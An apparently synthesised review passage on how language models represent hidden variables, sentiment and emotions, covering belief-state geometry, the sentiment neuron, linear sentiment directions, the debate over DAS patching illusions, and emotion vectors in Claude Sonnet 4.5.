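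b′ = bT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of bT⁽ˣ⁾)

Here b is the list of probabilities. The entry in row i and column j of the table T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that a machine in state i emits x and moves to state j. This extends the film review calculation to a cause that can change as the text goes on.

One of their example machines emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who starts at an unknown point and sees "01" knows that the random digit comes next. An observer who sees "10" knows only that the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. Both observers give the next digit a 50% chance of being 0, but the digit after that is certain to be 0 for the first observer and has only a 25% chance of being 0 for the second. A network that kept only its forecast for the next digit would lose this difference and predict worse one step later.

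When different beliefs give the same forecast for the next symbol, a probe that tells them apart must be finding more than that forecast. Shai, Marzen and colleagues tested this with a process that emits two random digits and then a third that depends on whether the first two match. The process leads to 36 distinct beliefs, many of which give the same next-symbol forecast. They fitted a linear map from the network's activations to the beliefs and measured how far apart the network placed each pair. Distances between the true beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's distances, while differences between next-symbol forecasts accounted for 31%. The network had therefore kept information that helps only with later predictions. The map worked only on the activations of all the layers together, so probing one layer at a time would have missed this information.

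In a second process, with three hidden states, the ideal beliefs form a fractal when plotted. The same fractal appeared in the last layer's 64 activations. A map from activations to beliefs, fitted on a fifth of the inputs, reproduced the fractal on the rest. The fractal disappeared when the researchers shuffled which belief went with which input.

These machines had at most five hidden states and three symbols. Shai, Marzen and colleagues also did not test whether the networks used the beliefs they encoded. They mention a hand-built transformer that solves the three-digit process perfectly but does not encode the beliefs linearly, so accurate prediction does not require a linear encoding, even though training tends to produce one.

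The formula above updates a belief one symbol at a time, but attention processes all the earlier tokens at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) showed that attention carries out a partial version of the update in parallel, and used this to predict the attention patterns of small trained networks in detail.

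A text has many hidden causes, such as its topic and its author's mood, and a network could track them jointly or separately. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined the output of five independent processes into a single stream with 432 distinct symbols and trained networks on it. Tracking every combination of states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately would take only 10. After training, 11 dimensions held 95% of the variation in the activations, and the parts for different processes were nearly at right angles to each other. Even when the researchers added noise that made separate tracking less accurate, the networks first learned to track the processes separately and moved away from this only gradually. If language models do the same, they could represent sentiment separately enough for a probe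 to read it without also reading the topic.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) moved the test closer to real language. An existing model wrote 400,000 short English documents while Jerpelea steered it along one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction changed about every twenty tokens, always to one of its two neighbours in a fixed circular order. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer from scratch on the documents. A probe on its activations identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, against 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the writing model. A control network, whose training text jumped between the eight directions in no particular order, reached 52% on the same documents. The first network's success therefore came mostly from recognising the current direction by its effect on the words, and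 less from having learned how the hidden variable moves. It had still learned the circular order, since the true order fitted its activations best out of the 2,520 possible ones.

The evidence from full-size models trained on ordinary text is weaker. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features that jointly encode a belief over three or more states. In five of the 13 candidate groups, the features together predicted upcoming tokens better than the best single feature did. One of these five, which appears to concern grammatical person, also had the highest steering score, 0.42, but a randomly chosen group of features scored 0.36. None of the 13 groups concerned sentiment.

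In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) came closer to studying sentiment. They interrupted stories after each sentence and asked a model to rate how happy, sad or frightening the story was so far. Separately, they recorded the model's activations on the stories without the question. Linear probes on these activations predicted the ratings for new stories, and steering the activations changed the ratings. The model had therefore formed the estimates before anyone asked for them. However, because nobody knows a story's true hidden state, the probes could only be checked against the model's own answers.

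Hidden variables can also lie along curves. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studied a language model's estimates of the average and spread of a set of numbers in its prompt. It found that these estimates lie on curved surfaces, and that steering one estimate along the curve disturbed the other less than steering it in a straight line.

A variable that forms because it helps prediction may also stop affecting behaviour after further training. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, trained small transformers on a process with two hidden parts, then trained them to choose actions for which only one part mattered. When this second stage used example answers, the main component of the irrelevant part remained 98% as decodable as before, but that part's effect on the network's choices fell to 15% of its earlier level. The effect survived when the training included a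 strong enough penalty for departing from the original network's behaviour. The same thing may have happened in Kwon's model, which encoded what people wanted but often replied as if it did not, though nobody has shown that its chat training was the cause.

### Can text alone teach communicative intent?

A writer's words give many clues to sentiment, but the writer's purpose is harder to recover because the training text never states it separately. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn this purpose. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that someone can use e to evoke. The training data contain only the expressions, so in their view the system has nothing from which to learn how expressions pair with intents.

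In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands exchange messages by telegraph. A very clever octopus taps the undersea cable, learns the statistical patterns of the messages, and eventually cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the speakers. It can keep up small talk. When the other speaker describes a new coconut catapult, the octopus can only send the kind of praise that followed similar messages before, because it has never connected the word "coconut" with a coconut. When she reports that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it has nothing useful to say. Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a leading model of the time, and got "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice in such cases. That weakens the example but doesn't settle the argument, because Bender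 and Koller limit their claim to systems trained only on text prediction, and developers have also trained these chatbots on people's judgements of their answers.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that predicting a document well requires inferring what sort of author wrote it. Text on the internet is contradictory as a whole, but each document usually comes from one author with fairly consistent beliefs and aims. Andreas claims that language models sometimes form partial representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations affect the text the models produce. The research group Simplex (2025) makes the same point in terms of hidden processes. A model trained on several sources must infer both which source is active and what state that source is in.

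Andreas first tests the claims on a toy encyclopedia with three types of author. Some believe one set of statements, some believe another, and some believe both, including the contradictions. Each of the 10,000 documents lists ten statements that its author believes. Andreas trained a recurrent network on these documents. This type of network reads text in order and carries a list of activations forward from step to step. The data didn't label the authors' types, but a linear probe on the activations at the fifth token identified them with 98% accuracy. When the network started from the average activations for the first type of author, 89% of what it wrote fitted that type. The second result is more informative, because a record of which statements had appeared so far would also be enough to identify most authors' types.

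Andreas requires only that a probe can read an author's intention and that changing that intention changes the output accordingly. The octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment could meet both conditions and still not know what a coconut is. Bender and Koller grant that whatever it learned reflects the speakers' intents, but they deny that this amounts to knowing what the messages mean. They would want evidence that a system can connect its words to things outside the text, especially in situations unlike those it has read about.

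Andreas's kind of test addresses whether a network has an internal variable for intent and uses it. Bender and Koller's argument limits what anyone can conclude from a positive result. They also cite an experiment in which BERT did very well at recognising sound arguments, then fell to chance once researchers had balanced the telltale words between right and wrong answers. A probe for intent needs the same check for telltale words. Researchers have since used probes to detect what a user wants in models that had not yet had any chat training, as Andreas's account predicts.

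### The sentiment neuron

Andreas's clearest example from real text is a network that Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained at OpenAI and described in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. It was a recurrent network with a single layer of 4,096 units, or neurons, each holding one activation. It read text one byte at a time, roughly a letter at a time in English, and predicted the next byte. It was trained on 82 million Amazon product reviews, about 38 billion bytes, without their star ratings. One pass through the data took a month on four graphics processors.

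To find out what the model had learned, Radford and colleagues ran labelled reviews through it and trained a logistic classifier on the activations after the last byte. On sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the classifier was 91.8% accurate, ahead of the previous record of 90.2%. With only a few dozen labelled examples, it matched some older systems trained on the full set. This suggested that only a handful of the model's 4,096 units mattered for the task, and one unit stood out when Radford and colleagues looked at the classifier's weights.

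This unit's values on IMDB film reviews formed two separate peaks, one for negative reviews and one for positive. A simple cut-off between them classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used every unit. The value also rose and fell within a review as the text moved between praise and complaint.

Part of this success could come from vocabulary. On the IMDB reviews, an earlier classifier based on counts of words and short phrases scored 91.87%, only slightly below the unit. On Yelp reviews of businesses, a classifier based on common phrases scored 95.64%, slightly above the 95.22% of the whole network. The network did much better than word counts on single sentences, which have fewer words to count. It scored 86.9% against 79.4% on one set of film-review sentences, and 91.4% against 81.8% on one set of product-review sentences. Even this is not a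 clean test of abstraction, because the network was trained on 82 million reviews and could have learned the valence of many words that were missing from the word-counting classifier's training data.

Radford and colleagues then had the network write reviews while they held the unit at a fixed value. At +1 it produced text such as "Best hammock ever!" and at −1 text such as "A waste of time and money." Some of the negative reviews still contained praise, which Radford and colleagues suggest is because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star ones. Even so, fixing the unit's value changed what the network wrote in the expected direction, an effect that a probe could not have shown.

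"Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment" offers two possible explanations for why the network gathered sentiment into one unit, without settling the question. The first is the argument from hidden causes. Sentiment is such an important part of a review that knowing it should help to predict the text, whereas a network trained on novels would have no comparable reason to track a reviewer's exact opinion. The second is that the network updates each unit through a separate multiplication, which may favour storing a variable in a single unit.

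### What removing the neuron showed

Radford and colleagues concluded from the small gap between 92.30% and 92.88% that the single unit held almost everything the network retained about sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, showed that this doesn't follow, because the other units also carry a good deal of information about sentiment. On the Stanford sentences, a classifier trained on all the units was 91.76% accurate. One trained on the 4,095 units other than the sentiment neuron was 91.87% accurate, and one trained on the sentiment neuron alone was 88.52% accurate. They also trained classifiers on 1,000 random sets of 100 units, and most of these beat the sentiment neuron on its own.

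This is evidence of redundancy, but it does little to show whether the language model relies on the neuron. A network could have two units that both track sentiment, with only the first affecting the next word. A classifier trained without the first unit would learn to use the second and do just as well. The network could not switch to the second unit because its weights are fixed, so losing the first would remove sentiment from its predictions. To test reliance, a researcher would have to hold the neuron at a neutral value while the network reads ordinary reviews and measure how much worse it predicts them. Neither study reports this test, and fixing the neuron at +1 or −1 shows only that the network can respond to it.

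Donnelly and Roegiest also added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence, and the accuracy of the classifier that used the final activations of all units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. That is about what it would score by calling every sentence positive. Adding "Terrible" lowered it to 72.16%. A single extra word had little effect on accuracy for full-length IMDB reviews, but ten extra positive words brought it down to 50.30%. The final activations evidently depend heavily on the last few words. When the classifier used the average activations over the whole text instead, it was 89.13% accurate on the Stanford sentences with "Wonderful" added, slightly above its score without the extra word. The sentiment of a whole review could therefore be recovered from this network, but not reliably from its activations at any single point in the text.

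The neuron was not an accident of one training run. The chip company Nvidia, and later Donnelly and Roegiest, trained the network again and found a similar unit. In both cases its values were reversed, with high values for negative text.

### Single neurons in transformers

Most researchers came to doubt that single neurons in a transformer would be so easy to interpret, and turned to sparse autoencoders to find better units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons had looked at neurons at the wrong point in the layer. After attention, each layer of a transformer computes a set of activations, applies a simple function to each one separately, and then combines the results into an adjustment to the residual stream. Earlier studies had mostly examined the values after this last step, while Arora and colleagues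 examined the ones before it.

In its main test, one study looked for the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to match verbs to subjects, as in "the parents are" and "the parent is". The researchers ranked neurons by their estimated effect on this choice and set all but the top ones to their average values. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb, and setting only those neurons to their averages removed almost all of it. Using activations from before the model mixes them together, rather than after, made the necessary set about 100 times smaller. With a better ranking method as well, the set of neurons could be as small as a set of sparse autoencoder features for the same task. In a second task, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. A small group of neurons encoded the state, and steering them changed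 the answer.

These results show that a small set of neurons can account for a behaviour, but they don't show that each neuron stands for one concept. Even the choice between "is" and "are" took about 200 neurons. Arora and colleagues did not study sentiment, but their explanation resembles Radford and colleagues' second suggestion. When a network applies a function to each activation separately, a variable that corresponds to a single activation has an advantage. Transformers don't apply such a function to the residual stream, and researchers have mostly looked for sentiment in them as a direction.

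## Is sentiment stored as a single direction?

The main evidence for a sentiment direction in transformers comes from *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* by Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024; preprint 2023). They worked mostly with GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small open models, and repeated parts of the study on Gemma, Qwen, StableLM and Mistral models. They first used template reviews such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is", which the model should continue with a word like "great". They fitted the direction to the model's activations at the adjective.

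The fitting methods included a logistic probe, the difference of averages and distributed alignment search (DAS), which chooses a direction by its effect on the output. Another method, clustering, splits the activations into two groups without using labels and takes the line between the groups' centres. It needed only 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives.

### Ordinary text and negation

Tigges and colleagues next scored words from a large collection of web pages along these directions. They took the words with the top and bottom 0.1% of scores and had GPT-4 label each as positive or negative in its context. In GPT-2 small, Gemma-2B and StableLM-3B, the scores matched GPT-4's labels for 68% to 93% of these words, depending on the model and the fitting method. The extreme scores also made sense for words far from film reviews, such as the medical terms "remission" and "migraine". Words with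 scores near the middle were mostly neutral.

These scores came from the first layer, where the model has combined little context, and GPT-4 was judging single words. The test therefore shows that the direction tracks how positive or negative individual words are, which a dictionary of word sentiment could also do.

Negation is a harder test, which a dictionary of fixed word values would fail. In "You never fail. Don't doubt it. I don't like you", the words "fail" and "doubt" contribute to praise and "like" to an insult. In GPT-2 small, the scores at "fail" and "doubt" began negative and turned positive within a few layers, while the score at "like" went from positive to negative. Over 27 such examples, the score changed sign between the first and tenth layers in 96% of cases with the clustering direction and in all cases with the logistic probe's direction.

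Tigges and colleagues also traced part of how GPT-2 small handles negation. One neuron responds to "hesitate" when it follows a negation. An early attention step links "hesitate" to the previous word if that word is "not", but not if it is "always". Another neuron responds to "but" after "not bad". The model may therefore handle negation partly through familiar word combinations rather than a general rule.

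### Removing the direction

Tigges and colleagues tested whether Pythia-2.8b uses the direction by giving it one-sentence film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, each followed by "Review Sentiment:", and comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. Removing the DAS direction at every token and every layer cut accuracy from 100% to 62%, where guessing would score 50%. On 2,000 longer reviews from IMDB, accuracy fell from 100% to 57%. The model lost 76% of its advantage over guessing on the one-sentence reviews and 86% on the longer ones. On the one-sentence reviews, removing random directions instead changed accuracy by less than 1%.

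The starting accuracy was 100% because Tigges and colleagues kept only reviews that the model already classified correctly. This makes sense for an ablation, which can't reduce accuracy on reviews the model already gets wrong. But it limits the result to reviews the model can classify, and sarcastic or mixed reviews were probably more common among those left out. Starting at 100% also means that any disturbance could only lower the score, so the comparison with random directions is essential. That comparison is an easy test to pass, because a random direction among thousands of dimensions overlaps very little with anything the model uses.

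### Swapping the direction

In a second experiment, Tigges and colleagues used activation patching on Pythia-1.4b. They again dropped the examples the model got wrong (17%), then paired 460 positive and negative phrases of equal length from the Treebank. At one layer, they swapped only the score along the sentiment direction between the two phrases in each pair and counted how often the model's answer flipped. The table gives the result for the best layer, with the difference of averages taken from their 2023 preprint.

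| How the direction was chosen | Answers flipped, template reviews | Answers flipped, Treebank reviews |
|---|---|---|
| By its effect on the output (DAS) | 100.0% | 53.5% |
| Logistic probe | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Difference of averages | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Clustering | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| At random | 0.0% | 0.6% |

All the directions came from template reviews, so it is impressive that any of them worked on real critics' sentences. But the direction chosen for its effect flipped about three times as many answers as the others. That difference fits poorly with Tigges and colleagues' view that all the methods find noisy versions of the same direction.

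The claim that sentiment has a single direction is based on cosine similarities between the directions that different methods find. In the first layer of Pythia-2.8b, the DAS direction has a cosine of 0.86 with the logistic probe's direction and 0.82 with the clustering direction, while random directions score close to zero. However, a cosine of 0.86 means that only 0.86², or 74%, of one direction's squared length lies along the other. The remaining 26% is at right angles to it. If later layers respond strongly to that perpendicular part, the two directions can sort texts almost equally well and still have very different effects on the output.

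The agreement is also weaker in other models. The cosine between the DAS and probe directions was 0.69 in StableLM-3B and 0.51 in Gemma-2B. In StableLM-3B, the cosine between the DAS and clustering directions was only 0.30. All these cosines come from the first layer, but on Treebank reviews, swapping worked best near the middle of the network.

The methods therefore seem to find directions that overlap by different amounts in different models. The probe, the difference of averages and clustering derive a direction from the texts alone, and their directions had similar effects in Pythia-1.4b. The DAS direction differs from these either because it is closer to what later layers use or because it relies on a response that ordinary reviews don't trigger.

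### One variable or several

Tigges and colleagues ask whether they found a universal sentiment direction or only the largest shared part of several more specific ones. To test this, they let DAS choose two or three directions at once. On Treebank reviews, flips fell from 53.5% with one direction to 49.0% with two and 39.4% with three. The part of sentiment that carries over from template reviews to real sentences may thus be one-dimensional, but this is little evidence about the parts that don't carry over. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* found that a shared direction accounts for only 17% to 30% of the squared difference between positive and negative versions of the same event. Some of the rest may belong to particular emotions, for which Claude Sonnet 4.5 has separate directions.

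It is also unclear whether there is one direction with praise at one end and complaint at the other, or one direction for each. Tigges and colleagues argue that this question has no definite answer, because the model also has a direction v for how emotionally charged a word is, regardless of sign. If s is the sentiment direction, then

p = v + s

n = v − s

give a direction p for positive words and a direction n for negative ones. Someone who starts with p and n can recover the other two, since s = (p − n)/2 and v = (p + n)/2. Both descriptions fit the same activations. The choice could still matter if the two ends develop differently, and *Negative Before Positive* (2026) argues that models process negative valence earlier than positive.

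### Could swapping create the effect?

DAS looks for whatever changes the output, so the warning from Makelov and colleagues about dormant pathways applies directly to the 53.5% figure. In their main experiment, GPT-2 small had to supply the name "Mary" in sentences where John gives something to Mary. DAS found a direction in one layer's inner activations that removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name. The layer's weights cancel part of that direction, so that part could not affect the output. Without it, the effect fell to 13.5%. Patching all the inner activations at that place made the model slightly more confident in the right name. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, although such a layer can't have learned anything about names.

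Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, defended the method in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Geiger is also an author of the sentiment study. They objected to the word "illusion" because the fact that a direction can change the output is a real fact about the network. They also considered the evidence weak. The direction for names flipped only 4.2% of the model's answers, which they read as a failure to find anything. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues had fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, so Wu and colleagues saw no reason to expect it to work on others.

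Makelov and colleagues had already addressed the first of these points about evidence. Several parts of a network often contribute to the same task, so one part can matter even if changing it alone doesn't flip the answer. But Wu and colleagues are right that a direction fitted to one pair provides little evidence about how a model stores facts in general.

Wu and colleagues' most technical argument is that the test for illusions also rejects sound directions. Their example is a toy network from the original paper. It turns an input x into three activations, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The output therefore equals the input, and the third activation carries the signal. Patching the third activation from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output to 5, as it should. When Wu and colleagues remove the part of this direction that the output ignores, patching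 along the remainder gives only 1.8, so the test would count even the third activation as an illusion.

The figure of 1.8 depends on a choice of scale. Removing part of a direction leaves it shorter than 1, but the patching formula assumes a length of exactly 1. After rescaling, patching along the remainder, which points along (0, 2, 1), gives the full 5. But the direction that Makelov and colleagues call illusory leaves the same remainder, so it also passes the test. The test cannot distinguish sound directions from illusory ones in this network because the network has a single output number, which depends on only one direction.

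The two sides disagree much less about the residual stream, where Tigges and colleagues did their swapping. In the task with names, swapping one direction there flipped 74.8% of answers in Makelov and colleagues' experiments and about 70% in Wu and colleagues'. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream because everything that earlier layers have computed at a token passes through it, so a variable can't bypass the intervention.

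Two further results make it unlikely that the sentiment finding is purely an artefact. In GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues patched the parts of the network that handle template reviews, at the adjective and the verb. Swapping only the sentiment direction there flipped 58.3% of answers, while swapping all the activations flipped 97%. The direction alone should have the smaller effect if the model normally passes sentiment through those parts. The clustering direction, which nobody chose for its effect on the output, also flipped 14.8% of Treebank pairs, compared with 0.6% for a random direction.

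The safest estimate of one direction's effect on real sentences is therefore about 15% to 17%, and the 53.5% may include effects that ordinary reviews never produce. The ablation results share this uncertainty because they also used the DAS direction. Ablation can also activate a dormant pathway. If a positive text has the activations (1, 0) and only the second one can affect the output, setting the score along the diagonal to zero changes the activations to (0.5, −0.5), which changes the output. Repeating the ablation with the clustering direction would be a simple check.

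### Sentiment at commas and full stops

Tigges and colleagues found that when a model answers a question about a review, it attends from the last token to the emotional words, but also gathers sentiment at tokens with no emotional content, such as commas, full stops and names. They call this gathering of sentiment the summarization motif.

In GPT-2 small, they traced the process on the template reviews. Each attention step consists of several heads, which work in parallel and each copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. Nine heads did most of the work:

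1. In the middle layers, some heads copy sentiment from the adjective and the verb to the word "movie" in "This movie is".
2. In later layers, other heads read the sentiment from "movie" and copy it to the last token, where the model chooses its next word.
3. Alongside them, a few heads copy sentiment to the last token directly from the adjective and the verb.

Pythia-2.8b used a longer route on stories with two characters. In one story, Carl hates parties and Jack loves them, both receive an invitation to a gala, and the model has to complete "Jack feels very" with "excited" or "nervous". Some attention heads copied Jack's preference from the comma after "Jack loves parties" to the second mention of "Jack" and to "feels". Later heads read it from those two positions.

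To measure how much the punctuation mattered, Tigges and colleagues exchanged what the heads copied for what they would have copied if the characters' tastes were reversed, while keeping fixed which tokens each head attended to. Exchanging only what came from the phrases, such as "Jack loves parties", reduced the model's preference for the right word by 38%. Exchanging only what came from commas and full stops reduced it by 37%, and exchanging everything reduced it by 75%. In five of the seven models they tested, the punctuation had a larger effect than the phrases. In Mistral-7b, the reductions were 100% for punctuation and 16% for phrases.

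The full stops also mattered more as the story got longer. Tigges and colleagues inserted irrelevant sentences about hats and bicycle rides after each preference. The ratio of the full stops' effect to that of the phrases before them rose from 0.29 with no extra text to 0.63 with 10 extra tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22. They suggest that models may depend on such summaries even more when inputs are long, though the longest insertion was only about a sentence or two.

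Real reviews gave a similar result. Removing the sentiment direction only at commas lowered Pythia-2.8b's accuracy on Treebank sentences from 100% to 82%, a drop almost half as large as the one from removing it everywhere. Every sentence in this test contained at least one comma, but nobody had arranged for the commas to follow emotional phrases. When Tigges and colleagues replaced all the activations at each comma with those of an average comma, accuracy fell to 81%. The commas therefore seem to have contributed little to this task besides sentiment along that one direction.

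The activations at the commas also show that the model computes sentiment before it is prompted to do so. In these tests, "Review Sentiment:" came after the review, so it could not have affected those activations.

### Where in the network sentiment appears

Tigges and colleagues found that sentiment directions transferred best near the middle of the model. In GPT-2 small, they tested the direction found by clustering on sentences about a traveller whose mood shows only in an adverb. It classified 50% of them correctly at the input, 84% after six layers and 61% after eleven. If sentiment were only a property of words, a direction fitted in the first layer should have worked as well as any other.

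Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, trained probes on every layer of three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They tried twelve kinds of classifier and six ways of combining tokens. When they used only the last token, the best layer for Treebank sentences was close to the middle in all three models, with accuracies from 93.5% to 95.3%. They conclude that sentiment is most concentrated in the middle layers.

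The middle-layer peak may show where the model gathers sentiment more than where it first represents it. In the same paper, a probe given the average, highest and lowest value of each activation across the whole sentence was 96.05% accurate at layer 3 of the 8-billion-parameter model and 95.99% accurate at layer 14, a difference of one sentence in a test of 1,821. A likely explanation is that the valence of separate words is available almost immediately. A probe that covers every token can combine this information right away, whereas a probe on the last token can't use it until attention has brought it there.

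The gap was even larger on a dataset labelled with six emotions. In the largest model, a probe that combined all the tokens reached 86.9% accuracy at layer 0, while the best probe on the last token reached 68.9%. Layer 0 contains little information about context, so most of these labels must be recoverable from vocabulary, and the high accuracy is weak evidence that the model represents emotion abstractly.

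Di Palma and colleagues also asked the models directly for each sentence's sentiment. The smallest model answered correctly for 72.1% of Treebank sentences, while a probe on its activations reached 94.5% accuracy. For the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 93.4% and 96.1%. Small models thus encode much more about sentiment than their answers show, but in this comparison the gap nearly closed in the largest model.

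The same pattern appears in diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once instead of writing them one after another. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) probed four of them. In Dream, which has 28 layers, accuracy rose from 88.5% at layer 0 to 98.2% at layer 17, and in the 32-layer LLaDA it rose from 86.4% to 97.3% at layer 20. Accuracy in both models started far above chance, and later layers eliminated most of the remaining errors. The two smaller models gained less. In one, SEDD, accuracy dipped from 81.5% to 77.8% before recovering to 83.2% in the last layer.

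### Sarcasm

Film reviews are mostly literal, so these accuracies don't show how a model represents a sarcastic message. Di Palma and colleagues suggest their method might extend to sarcasm but leave this to future work.

*Emo-H2A* (2026), which describes a robot face that a language model's activations control directly, includes a small test of sarcasm. It uses 200 sets of short texts based on a collection of sarcastic remarks. Each text describes circumstances and then quotes a speaker. In the sarcastic version, the circumstances are bad and the quotation is positive, as when a train is three hours late and a passenger says that the day is going well. In the sincere version, the circumstances are good and the quotation is identical. The study measured valence at the key positive word, such as "well", in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. Valence was 0.22 lower on average in the sarcastic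 version.

A dictionary would give "well" the same score in both versions, so the model's score must reflect context. But a lower score is not necessarily a negative one, and bad circumstances might lower the score of any positive word that follows them. The three versions in this test cannot separate this effect from sarcasm because none includes sincere praise in bad circumstances, such as a passenger sincerely saying, after the same delay, that the guard had handled it well. If the score fell just as much there, the drop would reflect the bad news and not the sarcasm.

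Word order also matters. In *Emo-H2A*, the circumstances came first, so attention could carry them forward to the positive word. In "Great, the update deleted my files again", the circumstances come after the positive word, and the full stop is the first punctuation mark that could hold the sentiment of the whole message. Measuring the score along the sentiment direction at the full stop would test whether the model registers the complaint. Replacing that score with one from a sincere message would then test whether the model's reply depends on it.

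## Do chatbots represent particular emotions, and whose?

A sentiment direction can't distinguish anger from grief, because both are negative. Someone who has just lost their files might be furious, frightened or tired, and each mood calls for a different reply. In a paper published in April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, looked for variables representing 171 specific emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, from "afraid" to "worthless". They then tested whose emotions these variables track and whether the variables affect what the chatbot does.

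### Building 171 emotion vectors

Claude itself wrote twelve one-paragraph stories about a character with each emotion for each of 100 topics, such as a delayed flight or a neighbour's fence, 205,200 stories in total. The instructions banned the emotion's name and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey it in other ways. One desperate character, for example, keeps refreshing his bank account. Every emotion had the same topics, so that its vector could not simply reflect a difference in topic.

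The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged the residual stream activations from the fiftieth token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. The vector for an emotion e is a difference of averages:

vₑ = μₑ − μ

Here μₑ is the average over the stories about that emotion, and μ is the average over all the emotions. Subtracting μ removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of fiction.

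Some of what remained had nothing to do with emotion. To remove it, the researchers recorded activations on emotionless dialogues and found the principal components, which are the directions along which those activations vary most. They kept enough components to account for half of the variation, then subtracted the part of each emotion vector that lay along them:

vₑ′ = vₑ − Σₖ (vₑ·pₖ)pₖ

Each pₖ is one of these components, with length 1. The reasoning is that differences among neutral texts can't be differences in emotion. This step made the readings less noisy, but the main findings also held without it. Most of the results come from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

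On a large collection of other documents, each vector was most active in passages that illustrated its emotion. The vectors also raised the probability of related words in the output, such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" for the "desperate" vector and "grief" and "lonely" for the "sad" vector.

### Valence and arousal

Psychologists often arrange emotions by valence and by arousal, which is how intense or activated an emotion is. Rage and gloom are both negative, but rage has high arousal and gloom has low. Sofroniew and colleagues found a similar arrangement among their 171 vectors. The first principal component accounted for 26% of the variation and correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of valence. The second accounted for 15% and correlated at 0.66 with ratings of arousal. Both correlations are based on the 45 emotions that had human ratings.

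The valence axis also appears in an open model. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the procedure on a version of Gemma 2 27B with no chat training, using 205,200 new stories written by Claude. The first component had a correlation of 0.72 with valence. The second reached a correlation of 0.67 with arousal, but only in late layers and with all 171 emotions included, so Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated.

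van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, studied two smaller chat models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. The highest correlations with valence were 0.76 and 0.83, but at different depths. In Apertus the correlation was near zero through the first half of the network and then rose sharply. In Gemma it peaked before the middle and then collapsed. The overall arrangement of Gemma's vectors changed little during the collapse, so the information about valence had probably moved off the first component and not disappeared.

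The correlation with arousal depended on which model had written the stories. It reached 0.45 in Apertus and 0.41 in Gemma with stories by Gemma, but only 0.17 and 0.21 with stories by Apertus. Some of the geometry that researchers find in a model may therefore come from the texts they use.

Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, used Reddit comments that people had labelled with emotions, rather than model-written stories. In Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the emotions formed a V, with neutral at the point and positive and negative emotions along the two arms. This fits human ratings, in which strongly positive and strongly negative emotions tend to have high arousal. However, Choi and Weber asked the models to name the emotion in each comment and used only the comments that a model labelled correctly, about 19%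 for Gemma. The V therefore describes the clearer cases, in models that had been asked to identify an emotion.

Small models at first seemed to be an exception. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) computed vectors for 20 emotions and found that no pair of opposites had a negative cosine. The lowest cosine between "happy" and "sad" was 0.32. Jeong suggests that small models may lack the capacity to organise emotions by valence.

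Jeong's positive cosines could also result from subtracting the average for neutral text rather than the average over all the emotions. Suppose that happy stories average (5, 1), sad stories (5, −1) and neutral text (0, 0), so that the first number rises for any emotional text. After subtracting the neutral average, the two emotion vectors have a cosine of 0.92. After subtracting the average of the two emotions, (5, 0), they become (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a cosine of −1. Anthropic's method makes the vectors sum to zero, which forces some pairs to have negative cosines in any model. Jeong's positive cosines are therefore weak evidence that small models lack valence.

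Sofroniew and colleagues treat the geometry only as a sanity check, because they expect a simple model of word meanings to produce something similar. Hollowell tested this in Gemma's token dictionary, where context plays no part. The correlation with valence was already 0.48 there, so much of the valence axis comes from vocabulary. The correlation with arousal was only 0.18.

### Emotion or emotional vocabulary?

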